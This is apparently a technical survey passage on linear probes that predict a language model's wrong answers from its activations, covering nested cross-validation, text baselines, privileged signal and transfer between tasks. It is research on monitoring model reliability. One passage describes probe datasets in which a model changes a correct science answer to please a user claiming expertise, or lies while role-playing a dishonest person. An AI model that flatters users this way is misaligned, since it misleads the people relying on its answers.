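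*Nested cross-validation* keeps the data used to choose a layer separate from the data used to score the probe. The builder divides the data into, say, five parts and sets one aside. Using only the other four, the builder compares the layers by repeatedly training on some of the data and testing on the rest, then trains a probe at the best layer. The builder uses the fifth part only to score that probe, then repeats the process with each part set aside in turn and averages the five scores. The inner comparison has to include every choice the builder makes by looking at results, such as the token and the strength of the penalty on large weights. Different answers to the same question should also stay in the same part, or the probe may score higher because its training data included that question.

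Lee and colleagues found an inflation of at most 0.010 in a nested test. Their datasets had between 4,135 and 20,000 examples, and the inflation could easily be larger in a study with a few hundred.

They also propose LayerMix, a method that avoids relying on a single layer. It ranks the layers by cross-validation within the training data, trains a separate probe on each of the top five, and averages the five predicted probabilities. It reached an average AUROC of 0.954, against 0.952 for the best single layer and 0.944 for an average over all layers. The gain over the best layer is tiny, but LayerMix doesn't need test data to find that layer. Scoring the layers and training the probes took about 35 seconds for 5,000 examples.

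### How much one direction carries

Lee and colleagues also tested how complicated a probe needs to be. Scores along the difference-of-means direction alone had an average AUROC of 0.834. Logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights reached 0.952, so the single direction achieved about three quarters of the regression's improvement over chance.

When they removed that direction from the activations, a logistic regression on what was left scored 0.499. They take this as confirmation that the signal depends on the direction, but the result follows from the arithmetic and would occur with any dataset. Removing the direction gives the two groups the same average. For n training examples, of which a fraction p are true, the slope of the logistic regression's training loss at w = 0 is

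n · p · (1 − p) · (mean(false) − mean(true))

When the averages are equal, the slope of the loss is zero at w = 0. The loss has no other minimum, so w = 0 is the best fit, and it gives every example the same score. The AUROC of 0.834 is the informative figure, because a single direction was not guaranteed to do so well.

The other coordinates still help raise the score from 0.834 to 0.952, apparently by correcting for variation along the main direction, as the second coordinate did in the earlier example. Shrinkage linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the direction for how the coordinates vary together, reached 0.920 and closed about 73% of that gap.

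More elaborate probes did not improve on logistic regression. A small neural network came within 0.002 of it in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and none of twelve other designs beat it. The strength of the regularization penalty mattered more. In instruction-tuned versions of the models, a penalty a thousand times stronger than a common default raised the AUROC at the best layer from 0.935 to 0.957. Some of the published methods in the comparison were designed for text that a model generates itself, so their low scores here don't show that they fail on such text.

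The builder of a monitor has to compute the direction from the kind of text that the monitor will read. Lee and colleagues based their main result on paired examples, in which the dataset supplies both true and false responses and the model only reads them. In a pilot with Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, they applied the direction from paired examples to 817 answers that the model had written. Its AUROC was 0.477, and it was almost at right angles to the direction computed from the generated answers. This supports the concern of Servedio and colleagues about training on artificial statements. Simple probes can still work on generated answers, since Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues successfully used a difference of averages on a model's own trivia answers.

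### Adding learned vectors to the input

A builder can also try to make the signal easier to read. Mrykhin and Malykh add a few extra vectors to the model's input, alongside the token vectors, and use a linear probe to read the resulting activation at a chosen token and layer. They train the probe and the extra vectors together to predict whether the answer is wrong, while keeping the model's own weights fixed. Five extra vectors of 4,096 coordinates each, plus the probe, come to 24,577 trained numbers.

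Putting the learned vectors at the beginning worked best in six of nine combinations of model and dataset. Every later token can then attend to them, so they can affect how the model processes the whole question and answer. The table gives the AUROC of an ordinary linear probe, then that of a probe with learned vectors. Both probes read the second-to-last token of the reply.

| Dataset | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
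|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.766 → 0.793 | 0.762 → 0.856 | 0.755 → 0.868 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.821 → 0.879 | 0.776 → 0.839 | 0.704 → 0.783 |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 0.514 → 0.519 | 0.700 → 0.734 | 0.737 → 0.838 |

Only the improvement for the smallest model on medical questions was within sampling error. In eight of the nine combinations, a probe that used the learned vectors before the model answered also outperformed the ordinary probe that read after the answer.

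Stronger baselines might shrink these gains. The ordinary probe used the weaker default penalty, which lowered scores by about 0.02 in experiments by Lee and colleagues, and it read a token near the end of the reply instead of the exact answer. Orgad and colleagues raised scores by as much as 0.18 just by reading the exact answer instead of the last token, so a builder should try that first.

The learned vectors did not reliably help on unfamiliar tasks. Mrykhin and Malykh trained them on two of the datasets and tested on the third, this time with Gemma 3 12B. The vectors raised the AUROC from 0.549 to 0.625 when trivia was held out and from 0.512 to 0.527 when medical questions were held out, but lowered it from 0.568 to 0.516 when maths was held out.

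They also take much more compute to train, because every update requires running the language model. Training took about 85 GPU minutes for the 8-billion-parameter model on trivia and about 27 hours for the largest model on maths. They can also add computation in use. Vectors at the start of the input change all the activations that follow and could change the answer, so a monitor that must not affect the answer has to process the text a second time.

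## Checking that the probe reads the model and not the text

Whichever token and layer the builder chooses, a high AUROC means only that the activations predict the model's errors. The information behind the prediction may come from the question. Most people would expect, without looking inside the model, that it would do better on "In which city is the Eiffel Tower?" than on "Who finished fourth in the men's 800 metres at the 1928 Olympics?" The vector at the end of a question holds information about the question's topic, its wording and how obscure its subject is, and a probe can predict errors well from that information alone.

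A probe that relies on topic cues may still be useful, but a small text classifier could probably make similar predictions without access to the monitored model. Topic cues also tend to fail when the questions change. The builder therefore needs to compare the probe with a *text baseline*, a predictor that sees the question or answer text but none of the monitored model's activations. *Privileged signal* is information about a model's correctness that is present in its own activations but not in another model's activations for the same question.

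### The controls, in order

The easiest check is to shuffle the right-or-wrong labels, repeat the whole procedure and confirm that the AUROC falls to about 0.5. A higher figure suggests a fault in the evaluation, such as choosing the layer on the test data. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) used 30 shuffles to check detectors of wrong answers. One probe that scored 0.729 with the real labels averaged 0.502 with shuffled ones. Thirty shuffles can expose a large fault but can't give a p-value below 1/31, or about 0.03. Shuffling also breaks any link between the labels and the text, so a probe that relies entirely on the text will still pass.

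The next baseline uses simple features of the question, such as its word count. Villuri and colleagues asked small models to write the conclusion of a logical argument. In tests of transfer, a baseline of four difficulty features, including the number of premises and the prompt length, beat every probe that read the activations before the answer. A stronger baseline trains a classifier on vectors from an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues included this kind of baseline in their tests.

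If the monitor reads activations after the answer, the baseline should take the answer as input too. The answer's length, its format and whether it breaks off in the middle can all predict whether it is right.

Comparing the probe with one trained on another language model's activations is a harder test than comparing it with one trained on an embedding, because a model of similar size can also pick up that the 1928 race is obscure. This comparison directly tests for privileged signal.

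The last comparison is with the monitored model's own output probabilities. These come from the model, so if they perform as well as the probe, the probe may still be reading the model, but the builder doesn't need the activations. In a yes-or-no task, for instance, Villuri and colleagues found that the larger models' logit margins ranked the cases almost as well as a probe did.

To measure how much the activations add, the builder can train one predictor on the baseline features and another on the same features plus the activations, then compare the two on the same held-out cases. Showing that the probe beats each baseline separately doesn't measure this.

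### What the question alone predicts

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, turned the embedding baseline into a measure called the Approximate Question-side Effect. They had Llama 3 8B answer a set of questions and marked its answers. They then encoded the same questions with sBERT, a sentence encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on its vectors to predict Llama's marks. The encoder is too small to store many facts, so they assume it can recognise a question's topic and type but not whether Llama knows the answer. The classifier's AUROC is the Approximate Question-side Effect. They estimate self-awareness by subtracting this score from the AUROC of a probe on Llama's own activations.

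Across six datasets, the question-side effect ranged from 0.67 to 0.83. Question type is one of the easily found cues behind it. On Mintaka, a set of trivia-style questions, Llama got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of those with a numerical answer, so a classifier gains a good deal just by recognising the type.

Other cues come from faulty labels. One question in ParaRel, the dataset with the largest effect, is which field Daniel Bernoulli worked in. The only accepted answer is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. A probe can then learn that questions about fields of work tend to be marked wrong, which has nothing to do with what the model knows.

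The questions in ParaRel also have topic labels, so Seo and colleagues could train on one group of topics and test on another. The table gives the AUROC with and without this split.

| Predictor of Llama's errors on ParaRel | Same topics in training and test | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Small encoder that reads only the question | 0.826 | 0.576 |
| Probe on Llama's activations | 0.888 | 0.703 |
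| Llama's token probabilities, with an instruction to answer in one word | 0.692 | 0.731 |

The probe's lead over the encoder grew from 0.06 to 0.13. Seo and colleagues infer that a probe makes more use of the model's own state once the shortcuts are gone. However, an AUROC can't exceed 1, so the encoder's score of 0.826 on the original split left less room for a lead. The probe closed about 35% of the gap between the encoder's score and a perfect one on the original split and about 30% on the new one, so its advantage did not grow on that scale. Scores fell similarly with a larger model, Llama 3 70B, from 0.860 to 0.533 for the encoder and from 0.899 to 0.687 for the probe.

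The last row of the table uses the average probability of the most likely first tokens of the answer. This average did far worse than the probe on familiar topics but slightly better on new ones. Seo and colleagues suggest that a single number can hold little information about the topic, so a predictor built on it can't come to depend on topic cues. The model's own probabilities are therefore worth testing as a baseline, even when they do much worse than the probe on the original data.

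The subtraction probably overstates how much a probe learns about the model. It counts whatever the small encoder misses as self-awareness, including signs of difficulty that any larger model would detect from the text. For example, the encoder may capture that a question is about sport but not how obscure a fourth place in 1928 is. Ruling this out requires comparing the probe with a separate model about as capable as the monitored one.

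### Questions on which two models disagree

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using questions from five datasets. Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA test factual recall, because the models had to answer without supporting documents. MATH and GSM1K test mathematics. Each dataset contains 10,000 questions, except Mintaka, which has about 4,000, and GSM1K, which has about 1,000.

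Ashuach and colleagues trained logistic regressions to predict whether a model answers correctly. For Llama, for example, they trained one on Llama's own activations at the last token of the question and others, with the same labels, on the activations of Gemma, Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter embedding model. They did this at every fifth layer with nested cross-validation and averaged the AUROC over the layers. They define the premium gap as the advantage of the model's own activations over the best outside source.

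On the full test sets, the outside probes performed almost the same as the models' own probes. In mathematics, they matched for all three models. In factual recall, only Gemma's own probe had a clear advantage. Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so its advantage seems to come from generally richer representations rather than special access to its own state.

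This result does not rule out privileged signal, because the models agree too often for the full test to reveal it. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. If two models each get half the questions right and agree on 80%, a score that perfectly tracked the second model's correctness would predict the first model's with an AUROC of 0.80, even though it contained no information specific to the first model. So a probe on the outside model can do well by detecting what that model knows.

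Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes again on the *disagreement subset*, the questions that one model of a pair got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, the target is wrong whenever the outside model is right, so tracking the outside model's knowledge no longer helps.

Within this subset, the target's labels are the exact reverse of the outside model's. A probe trained there on the outside model's activations could learn to recognise when the outside model is right, reverse the prediction, and score well without any information about the target. To prevent this, they trained the probes on all the questions and used the subset only for testing.

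The table gives the premium gap in AUROC, first on the full sets and then on the disagreement subsets. These figures come from a stricter version of the experiment that added a larger model, Qwen3 32B, to the outside sources.

| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.017 → +0.023 | +0.018 → +0.034 | +0.021 → +0.025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.002 → +0.032 | 0.000 → +0.018 | −0.012 → +0.020 |
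| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.005 → +0.016 | −0.010 → +0.015 | −0.007 → +0.015 |

All nine gaps on the disagreement subsets were positive, and seven were statistically significant. Excluding the larger model from the outside sources made all nine significant. Replacing the logistic regression with a small neural network gave the same pattern. One model having richer activations in general can't explain this pattern, because in each pair, each model's activations predict that model better than the other model's activations do, on the same questions. On MATH, however, the models' own activations scored between 0.004 and 0.011 below the best outside source.

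Ashuach and colleagues summarise the factual advantage as about 5%, meaning that the model's own activations close about 5% of the distance between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect one. The gain in AUROC itself is only 0.015 to 0.034. On TriviaQA, Gemma's gain of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the distance, which implies that the best outside probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. The same calculation puts the models' own probes between about 0.50 and 0.57 in all nine cases. On the full TriviaQA set, Gemma's own probe had scored about 0.75.

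Part of that fall comes from the choice of questions. The subset leaves out questions that both models find easy or both find hard, which are the ones a probe ranks most reliably. The score of 0.53 therefore does not estimate how a monitor would perform on ordinary traffic. But on the remaining questions, where a signal about this particular model would be most valuable, a probe at the end of the question was barely better than chance.

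Leaving the probes unchanged can also lower the outside probes' performance by more than the harder questions alone would. In the full training set, signs that the outside model knows an answer usually mean that the target knows it too, so an outside probe learns to count them in the target's favour. It still does so on the disagreement questions, where those signs suggest the opposite. Ashuach and colleagues treat the larger fall of the outside probes as evidence of privileged signal, and it is, since the probes could not be misled in this way unless each model's activations carried something specific to that model. But the size of the gap reflects both the information that the target's activations add and the errors that the outside model's activations cause.

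The advantage also depends on depth. On factual questions, the gap was around zero or slightly negative in the early layers, became reliably positive from about layer 10 to 15, and grew towards the later layers. This fits the idea that a model retrieves what it has stored about a subject over successive layers. At the best layer, rather than averaged across layers, the gaps ranged from 0.030 to 0.081, though the models' own probes still scored below 0.60. On MATH, the gap was close to zero at every depth. On GSM1K, the outside probes were ahead at most depths, but each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions, and with a sample that small, taking the best of several outside sources biases the comparison in their favour.

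Much of the signal that the models share seems to come from the names and nouns in a question. In another control, Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a sentence that only listed its entities and nouns as topics of a text, and trained probes on the model's activations for that sentence. These probes kept 75% of the original probes' above-chance performance on TriviaQA, 74% on HotpotQA and 54% on Mintaka. They kept 76% on MATH, probably because words like "eigenvalue" indicate a difficult problem. On GSM1K they fell to chance, since nouns like "savings account" don't indicate how hard the calculation is.

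A builder who wants to predict a model's errors before it answers may therefore do about as well with a probe on a second model, or even on an embedding model, as with a probe on the monitored model. The monitored model's own activations are worth using mainly for factual questions, and even there the measured gain is small. Ashuach and colleagues read only the last token of the question, so their results don't show how much privileged signal exists at the exact answer or just after it.

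### Answers that give themselves away

Once the model has answered, a text baseline can use the answer too. In their experiment with written conclusions, Villuri and colleagues also compared probes on the writing model's activations with ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

The first labels for the answers came from a keyword rule. With these labels, the text features had an AUROC of 0.870 when tested for transfer, and the probe had 0.856. Two advanced language models then judged the answers and agreed in at least 99% of cases. With their labels, the text features did much better than the probe. For a model of 4 billion parameters, the text features scored 0.947 under a strict standard of correctness and 0.970 under a lenient one, against 0.818 and 0.837 for the probe. Combining the text features with the activations gave no improvement. The models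 mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are visible in the text without a probe.

The keyword labels partly measured how long and complete an answer looked, so a probe could predict them from activations that reflect length. If the correct conclusion is "the server restarts and the alert clears", an answer that says the alert does *not* clear contains all the right keywords and could count as correct, while a short answer contains few of them and counts as wrong. Testing on new arguments doesn't expose the problem, because the keyword rule favours long answers there too. When Villuri and colleagues switched to the judges' strict labels, the share of correct answers fell from 15.7% to 5.5%.

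The activations may still have contained information about correctness, but the experiment couldn't detect it because the answer text already explained the probe's success. Villuri and colleagues therefore changed the task so that the model gives only a one-word verdict on a proposed conclusion, which leaves the probe no differences in length or format to exploit.

Benchmarks can have similar faults built in. Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, using up to twelve open models. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains a correct answer as well as a wrong one. To test how much the wording reveals, they scored the similarity between the wrong answer and the reference answer by their shared words, giving rare words more weight. On HaluEval, a common benchmark for question answering, this score alone reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 1.00 for two of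 the activation-based methods.

The similarity score uses the reference answer, which a deployed monitor wouldn't have, so it is better treated as a warning about the dataset than as a rival detector. A high score also can't prove that a probe uses the same cue. More direct evidence comes from their own probe, DRIFT, which reads the differences between activations at four of the upper layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval in the usual format but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. Some of that drop may come from the switch to self-written text, since the direction that Lee and colleagues computed from paired examples also stopped working after that switch.

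The probes performed differently on the two datasets with freely written answers. DRIFT and SAPLMA, a simpler probe on a single layer, both scored 0.91 on HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields. It is unclear how much of this score is independent of the wording, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu report the text control on HaluBench as 0.77 in their results table but about 0.50 in a diagram. On RAGTruth, a set of answers based on retrieved documents, the two probes scored 0.47 and 0.46. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 there and call the benchmark unsolved, but their table also lists a method that compares ten sampled answers and scores 0.78.

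### Probing a model that only reads the answer

RAGTruth is easier for probes than those scores suggest. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports an AUROC between 0.879 and 0.894 on it for probes that don't use the activations of the models that wrote the answers. Instead, a second model, the observer, reads the retrieved documents, the question and the finished answer without generating any text. A logistic regression on the observer's activations, taken from a layer near the middle and averaged over the answer's tokens, then predicts whether the answer contains anything that the documents don't support. Four observers with between 3 and 14 billion parameters gave similar results.

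The amount of training data probably explains much of the difference. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on 400 RAGTruth examples, 80% of the 500 they used, to fit more than 49,000 weights. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 examples. Even with that many, a probe on all the coordinates with the default penalty fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored only 0.786 to 0.851 on the test set. Reducing the activations to 512 combined coordinates, or strengthening the penalty, closed most of that gap. In another published evaluation, which Rathmayr and colleagues cite, SAPLMA scored 0.803 on RAGTruth answers by Llama models.

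Rathmayr and colleagues also checked whether the probe relied on cues in the text, such as answer length. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.664, since longer answers have more room for unsupported claims. When they divided the answers into ten groups by length and compared answers only within each group, the best probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of its performance.

Which model wrote each answer matters more. The test set mixes answers from six models, and the share with unsupported content ranges from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral 7B. A probe could raise its score by recognising each model's style and ranking all of Mistral's answers as riskier than GPT-4's. Computing the AUROC separately for each model's answers and averaging the results removes that advantage and gives 0.857. The same check suits any test set that pools several topics, question types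 or models.

A monitor of this kind works even for models whose activations can't be accessed, such as those that companies offer only as an online service. It also doesn't seem to need retraining for each new model. When Rathmayr and colleagues left one of the six models out of the training data, the AUROC on that model's answers changed little, and they estimated the likely drop at no more than about 0.02. However, all six models date from 2023.

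Probing the observer's activations also worked far better than prompting it for an answer. With a single untuned prompt, the observers' own yes-or-no probabilities scored between 0.418 and 0.728. A text classifier trained on the same data to mark unsupported passages scored 0.864 alone and 0.924 when averaged with the best probe.

An observer is well suited to this target because the documents and the answer contain everything needed to decide whether the documents support the answer. But the disagreement subsets suggest that some of the information about whether a model has stored a fact exists only in the model itself. Rathmayr and colleagues did not probe the activations of the models that wrote the answers, so how much an observer loses without access to them is still unknown. Four of the six models have public weights, so the two approaches could be compared on two thirds of the test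 set.

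## Testing the probe on tasks it was not trained on

A probe that passes these checks on trivia may still fail on other kinds of questions. To find out, a builder can train a separate probe on each of several tasks, test every probe on every task, and arrange the AUROCs in a *transfer matrix*. The numbers in this example matrix are invented.

| Trained on | Tested on trivia | Tested on birth years | Tested on word problems |
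|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Birth years | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Word problems | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows each probe's score on new questions from its own training task. The other cells measure transfer. It is fairest to compare probes within a column, because they are tested on the same questions. On birth years, the trivia probe scores 0.71 and the probe trained on birth years scores 0.80, so the trivia probe achieves (0.71 − 0.50) / (0.80 − 0.50), or 70%, of the birth-year probe's performance above chance.

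The trivia probe scores at chance (0.50) on word problems, while a probe trained on word problems scores 0.74. The activations therefore contain a signal that the trivia direction misses. If the probe trained on word problems had also scored 0.50, the builder would have learned nothing about transfer, because even training on word problems would not have produced a working probe at the chosen token and layer.

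The birth-year probe fails differently on word problems, where it scores 0.35 and ranks wrong answers above right ones more often than not. It has detected something related to correctness, but with the sign reversed. A monitor that used it would do worse than one that flagged answers at random.

### From trivia to arithmetic and word problems

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted a difference-of-means direction to TriviaQA for each of six models. They then tested it on questions about people's birth years, the countries that cities belong to and Olympic gold medals, and on simple arithmetic (such as 531 times 955) and GSM8K. They chose the layer using 10,000 trivia questions that they kept out of the later tests.

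The first number in each cell below is the AUROC of the trivia direction. The second is the AUROC of the embedding baseline, a logistic regression on the question's embedding. Both were trained only on trivia.

| Model | Trivia | Birth years | Cities | Arithmetic | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 / 0.852 | 0.722 / 0.630 | 0.732 / 0.663 | 0.858 / 0.528 | 0.680 / 0.623 | 0.534 / 0.558 |
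| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 / 0.759 | 0.708 / 0.583 | 0.880 / 0.672 | 0.835 / 0.449 | 0.770 / 0.568 | 0.499 / 0.573 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 / 0.807 | 0.800 / 0.723 | 0.842 / 0.708 | 0.837 / 0.400 | 0.586 / 0.622 | 0.601 / 0.584 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.735 / 0.790 | 0.825 / 0.709 | 0.879 / 0.663 | 0.847 / 0.337 | 0.638 / 0.601 | 0.552 / 0.576 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 / 0.846 | 0.760 / 0.673 | 0.880 / 0.710 | 0.782 / 0.493 | 0.645 / 0.638 | 0.579 / 0.559 |
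| Ministral 8B | 0.734 / 0.789 | 0.680 / 0.623 | 0.840 / 0.682 | 0.844 / 0.454 | 0.670 / 0.626 | 0.578 / 0.598 |

The trivia direction transferred to simple arithmetic in every model, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.86, but scored only between 0.50 and 0.60 on the word problems in GSM8K. The presence of numbers alone therefore doesn't explain the low scores on word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues split each dataset into five parts, and the results varied little between them (standard deviation at most 0.035). Adding more trivia questions to the training set left the GSM8K score near chance.

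A direction fitted to GSM8K itself classified 65% to 67% of held-out cases correctly in each of the six models, where guessing would give 50%. The activations therefore carry a modest signal about word problems that a linear probe can find but the trivia direction misses.

The failure on GSM8K depends partly on the prompt. The solved examples in it gave only a final number, which encouraged the models to answer without writing out any working. The models got between 11% and 44% of the problems right. The failure may not occur with a model that reasons in writing first.

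Transfer also depended on the layer. For Llama 3.3 70B, the best layer for trivia was layer 76 of 80. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues instead picked the best layer for each test dataset, they chose layer 32 for both kinds of maths, and the AUROC rose from 0.835 to 0.979 on arithmetic and from 0.499 to 0.625 on GSM8K. Picking a layer by its test score inflates the result, but choosing among about 20 layers with thousands of questions can't explain gains this large. Testing transfer at only one layer may therefore underestimate it, though 0.625 is still poor.

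Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence also did better than the trivia direction on arithmetic (AUROC 0.913) and GSM8K (0.598). In the other five models, stated confidence scored at most 0.623 on either task.

### Why the embedding baseline falls behind

On trivia, the embedding baseline beat the direction in every model except Llama 3.3 70B. On the other five datasets, the direction beat the baseline in 25 of the 30 comparisons, including all 18 on birth years, cities and arithmetic. On arithmetic, the baseline fell below 0.5 in five of the six models, so what it had learned about hard trivia questions was slightly misleading there.

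Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a transferable signal of the model's own competence that the question's text lacks. But the two predictors differ in their classifiers as well as their inputs. The direction is a difference of means computed from activations, while the baseline is a logistic regression on embeddings of the question. A logistic regression can fit the peculiarities of trivia more closely than a difference of means. When the team replaced it with gradient-boosted decision trees, which are more flexible still, the baseline for all six models improved on trivia and got worse on birth years, cities, medals and GSM8K. Some of the direction's advantage outside trivia may therefore come from its simpler classifier. Fitting a difference of means to the embeddings would test this.

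A representation of how well known each city is might also be enough to explain the probe's good transfer to cities. A probe on another language model's activations, like those Ashuach and colleagues used, would test this.

Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as wrong. They found that the replies scored lower along the trivia direction than other wrong answers, so counting them as wrong may have raised some of the transfer scores.

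A threshold set on one task can also fail on another even when the probe still mostly ranks right answers above wrong ones. On arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B's trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.835, but with a threshold set on trivia it classified only 52% of cases correctly, against 50% for guessing. If the scores of right and wrong answers formed bell curves of equal width, a well-placed threshold would have classified about 75% correctly. The scores had evidently shifted relative to the threshold. The same happened with Ministral 8B on cities, where the AUROC was 0.840 and the accuracy was 50%.

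### Do tasks share a direction?

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained directions on each of the other datasets. The directions for cities and birth years were fairly close to each other and to the trivia direction, but most of the rest were nearly at right angles, and transfer between the smaller datasets was inconsistent. The trivia direction transferred best overall, probably because trivia questions cover so many subjects. Some researchers explain patterns like this by proposing that a model represents correctness separately for each kind of task. Others think it has a common representation that probes trained on one dataset fail to isolate.

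Orgad and colleagues favour separate representations. They built a transfer matrix for ten datasets, including trivia, maths, film reviews and common-sense reasoning. For each test dataset, they used the token and layer that worked best on it, which gives transfer a better chance. Most cells for Mistral 7B Instruct were above 0.5, which looked like broad transfer.

They then subtracted the AUROC of the best predictor based on the model's output alone, which was the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens. Few probes trained on a different task beat that predictor, and those that did were mostly tested on tasks that need similar skills to the ones they were trained on. Probes transferred among datasets that require recalling facts, and among datasets that require common-sense reasoning.

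Subtracting the logit baseline's score from the probe's shows whether a transferred probe improves on the logit, which needs no training and is available on any new task. It is harder to tell from the difference whether the tasks share a representation. The baseline scored 0.75 on trivia, 0.71 on maths and 0.53 on WinoBias, so a transferred probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would score −0.05, −0.01 or +0.17 after subtraction, depending on the test task. Since a model computes its logits from its activations, a shared direction for confidence could also affect both the probe and the baseline, in which case the subtraction would remove the evidence for that direction.

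Orgad and colleagues also hide reversals by reporting whichever is larger, the AUROC or one minus the AUROC, so a probe that scores 0.28 appears as 0.72. This makes sense for testing whether two tasks have any information in common, but someone using the probe as a monitor would need labelled cases from the new task to know that its scores should be reversed. The measure also inflates results that are at chance. If the true AUROC is 0.50 and the sampling error is 0.03, the reported value averages about 0.52.

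Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reach a similar conclusion from seven datasets. They had a model answer the questions, recorded its activations at the end of each reply, and trained a logistic regression probe on each dataset. In Qwen 2.5 7B, probes transferred between sets of general factual questions but not to or from biology or maths questions. Most pairs of probes had weights with a cosine similarity below 0.5. Pairs with more similar weights tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59), so similarity accounted for about 35% of the variation in transfer.

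Azizian and colleagues also trained probes on six datasets and tested them on the seventh, and performance still dropped substantially whichever dataset was held out. A more elaborate design, in which a learned switch chose among 16 small neural networks, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets.

They also tested whether the six probes could be combined to work on the seventh task. They built a new probe as a weighted sum of the six, with the weights fitted to the seventh task, and it did worse than a probe trained on that task without this constraint. This is stronger evidence than the angles because it measures performance. It shows that part of each task's signal is specific to that task, but it doesn't rule out a smaller part that the tasks share.

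### What varied training data can recover

Liu, Chen and colleagues argued earlier for a shared direction in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024). They used Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. A logistic regression trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, classified 82% of new TruthfulQA cases correctly but only 54% of cases from eight other datasets, where guessing would give about 50%.

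They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, which cover three other kinds: answering factual questions, summarising and completing sentences. Accuracy rose to 69% with logistic regression and 70% with a difference of means. The variety of the training data mattered much more than the amount, since ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800.

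The gain over a probe trained on one dataset is large, but "universal" is a strong word for 70% accuracy. Logistic regression reached 79% when training also included examples from the test datasets, so a good part of the signal did not transfer. Asking the model whether the answer was correct gave 65%. In the larger Llama 2 13B, asking gave 73% and the difference-of-means probe gave 74%. The probes judged answers taken from the datasets or written by another language model, not the model's own mistakes.

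Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that both camps are partly right because some directions work for every kind of truth, some for only one, and many for a few. A probe trained on one dataset combines these directions, and how well it transfers to other datasets depends on the mixture.

Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. They added two kinds of lie. In the first, the model changed its answer to a science question because a user who claimed to be an expert preferred a different answer. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Since the user then expects false statements, they labelled the true statements as the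 lies.

Probes trained on ordinary statements were close to chance on both, with AUROCs of about 0.55. The probe trained on the dishonest-person data scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance. True statements counted as lies in its training data, so it probably learned to recognise literal truth and give it a low score. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of about 0.72. A builder who looked only at the distance from 0.5 would miss that the probe had learned the opposite of the intended target.

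Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the datasets together. It did about as well on each dataset as a probe trained on that dataset alone. One direction can therefore work for all of them, even though training on a single dataset had often failed to find it.

### Why failed transfer doesn't rule out a shared direction

An example with two coordinates shows how this can happen. Suppose the first coordinate is higher for right answers on every task. The second tracks something like how famous the subject is, and is higher for right answers on trivia but lower for right answers on law questions. The average for right answers minus the average for wrong answers is (1, 2) on trivia and (1, −1) on law.

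A difference-of-means probe trained on trivia has weights w = (1, 2). On law questions, the difference between the average right and wrong answers is (1, −1), so the probe scores right answers lower on average, by 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1. Its accuracy would fall below chance, even though the first coordinate alone works on both tasks. Averaging the two tasks' differences gives w = (1, 0.5), which scores right answers higher on average, by 2 on trivia and 0.5 on law. Nothing in the trivia data favored the first coordinate, because the second was more useful there.

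The success of joint training is also ambiguous. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on all seven of their datasets and found that it did only slightly worse than the seven specialised probes. Adding up the weights of the specialised probes worked about as well. They take this as a sign that the directions are separate, because overlapping directions would have interfered with one another.

A probe that works on every task may be a combination of specialised directions. For example, if two tasks used entirely separate directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the sum (1, 1) could still serve both, provided that the second coordinate hardly varied on the first task and the first hardly varied on the second. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility. When they added directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, most of the specialised ones shifted the model slightly towards correct answers, while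 the general one shifted it slightly away from them. The distinction matters for changing the model's behaviour, but monitoring only requires a direction that predicts well on the monitored tasks.

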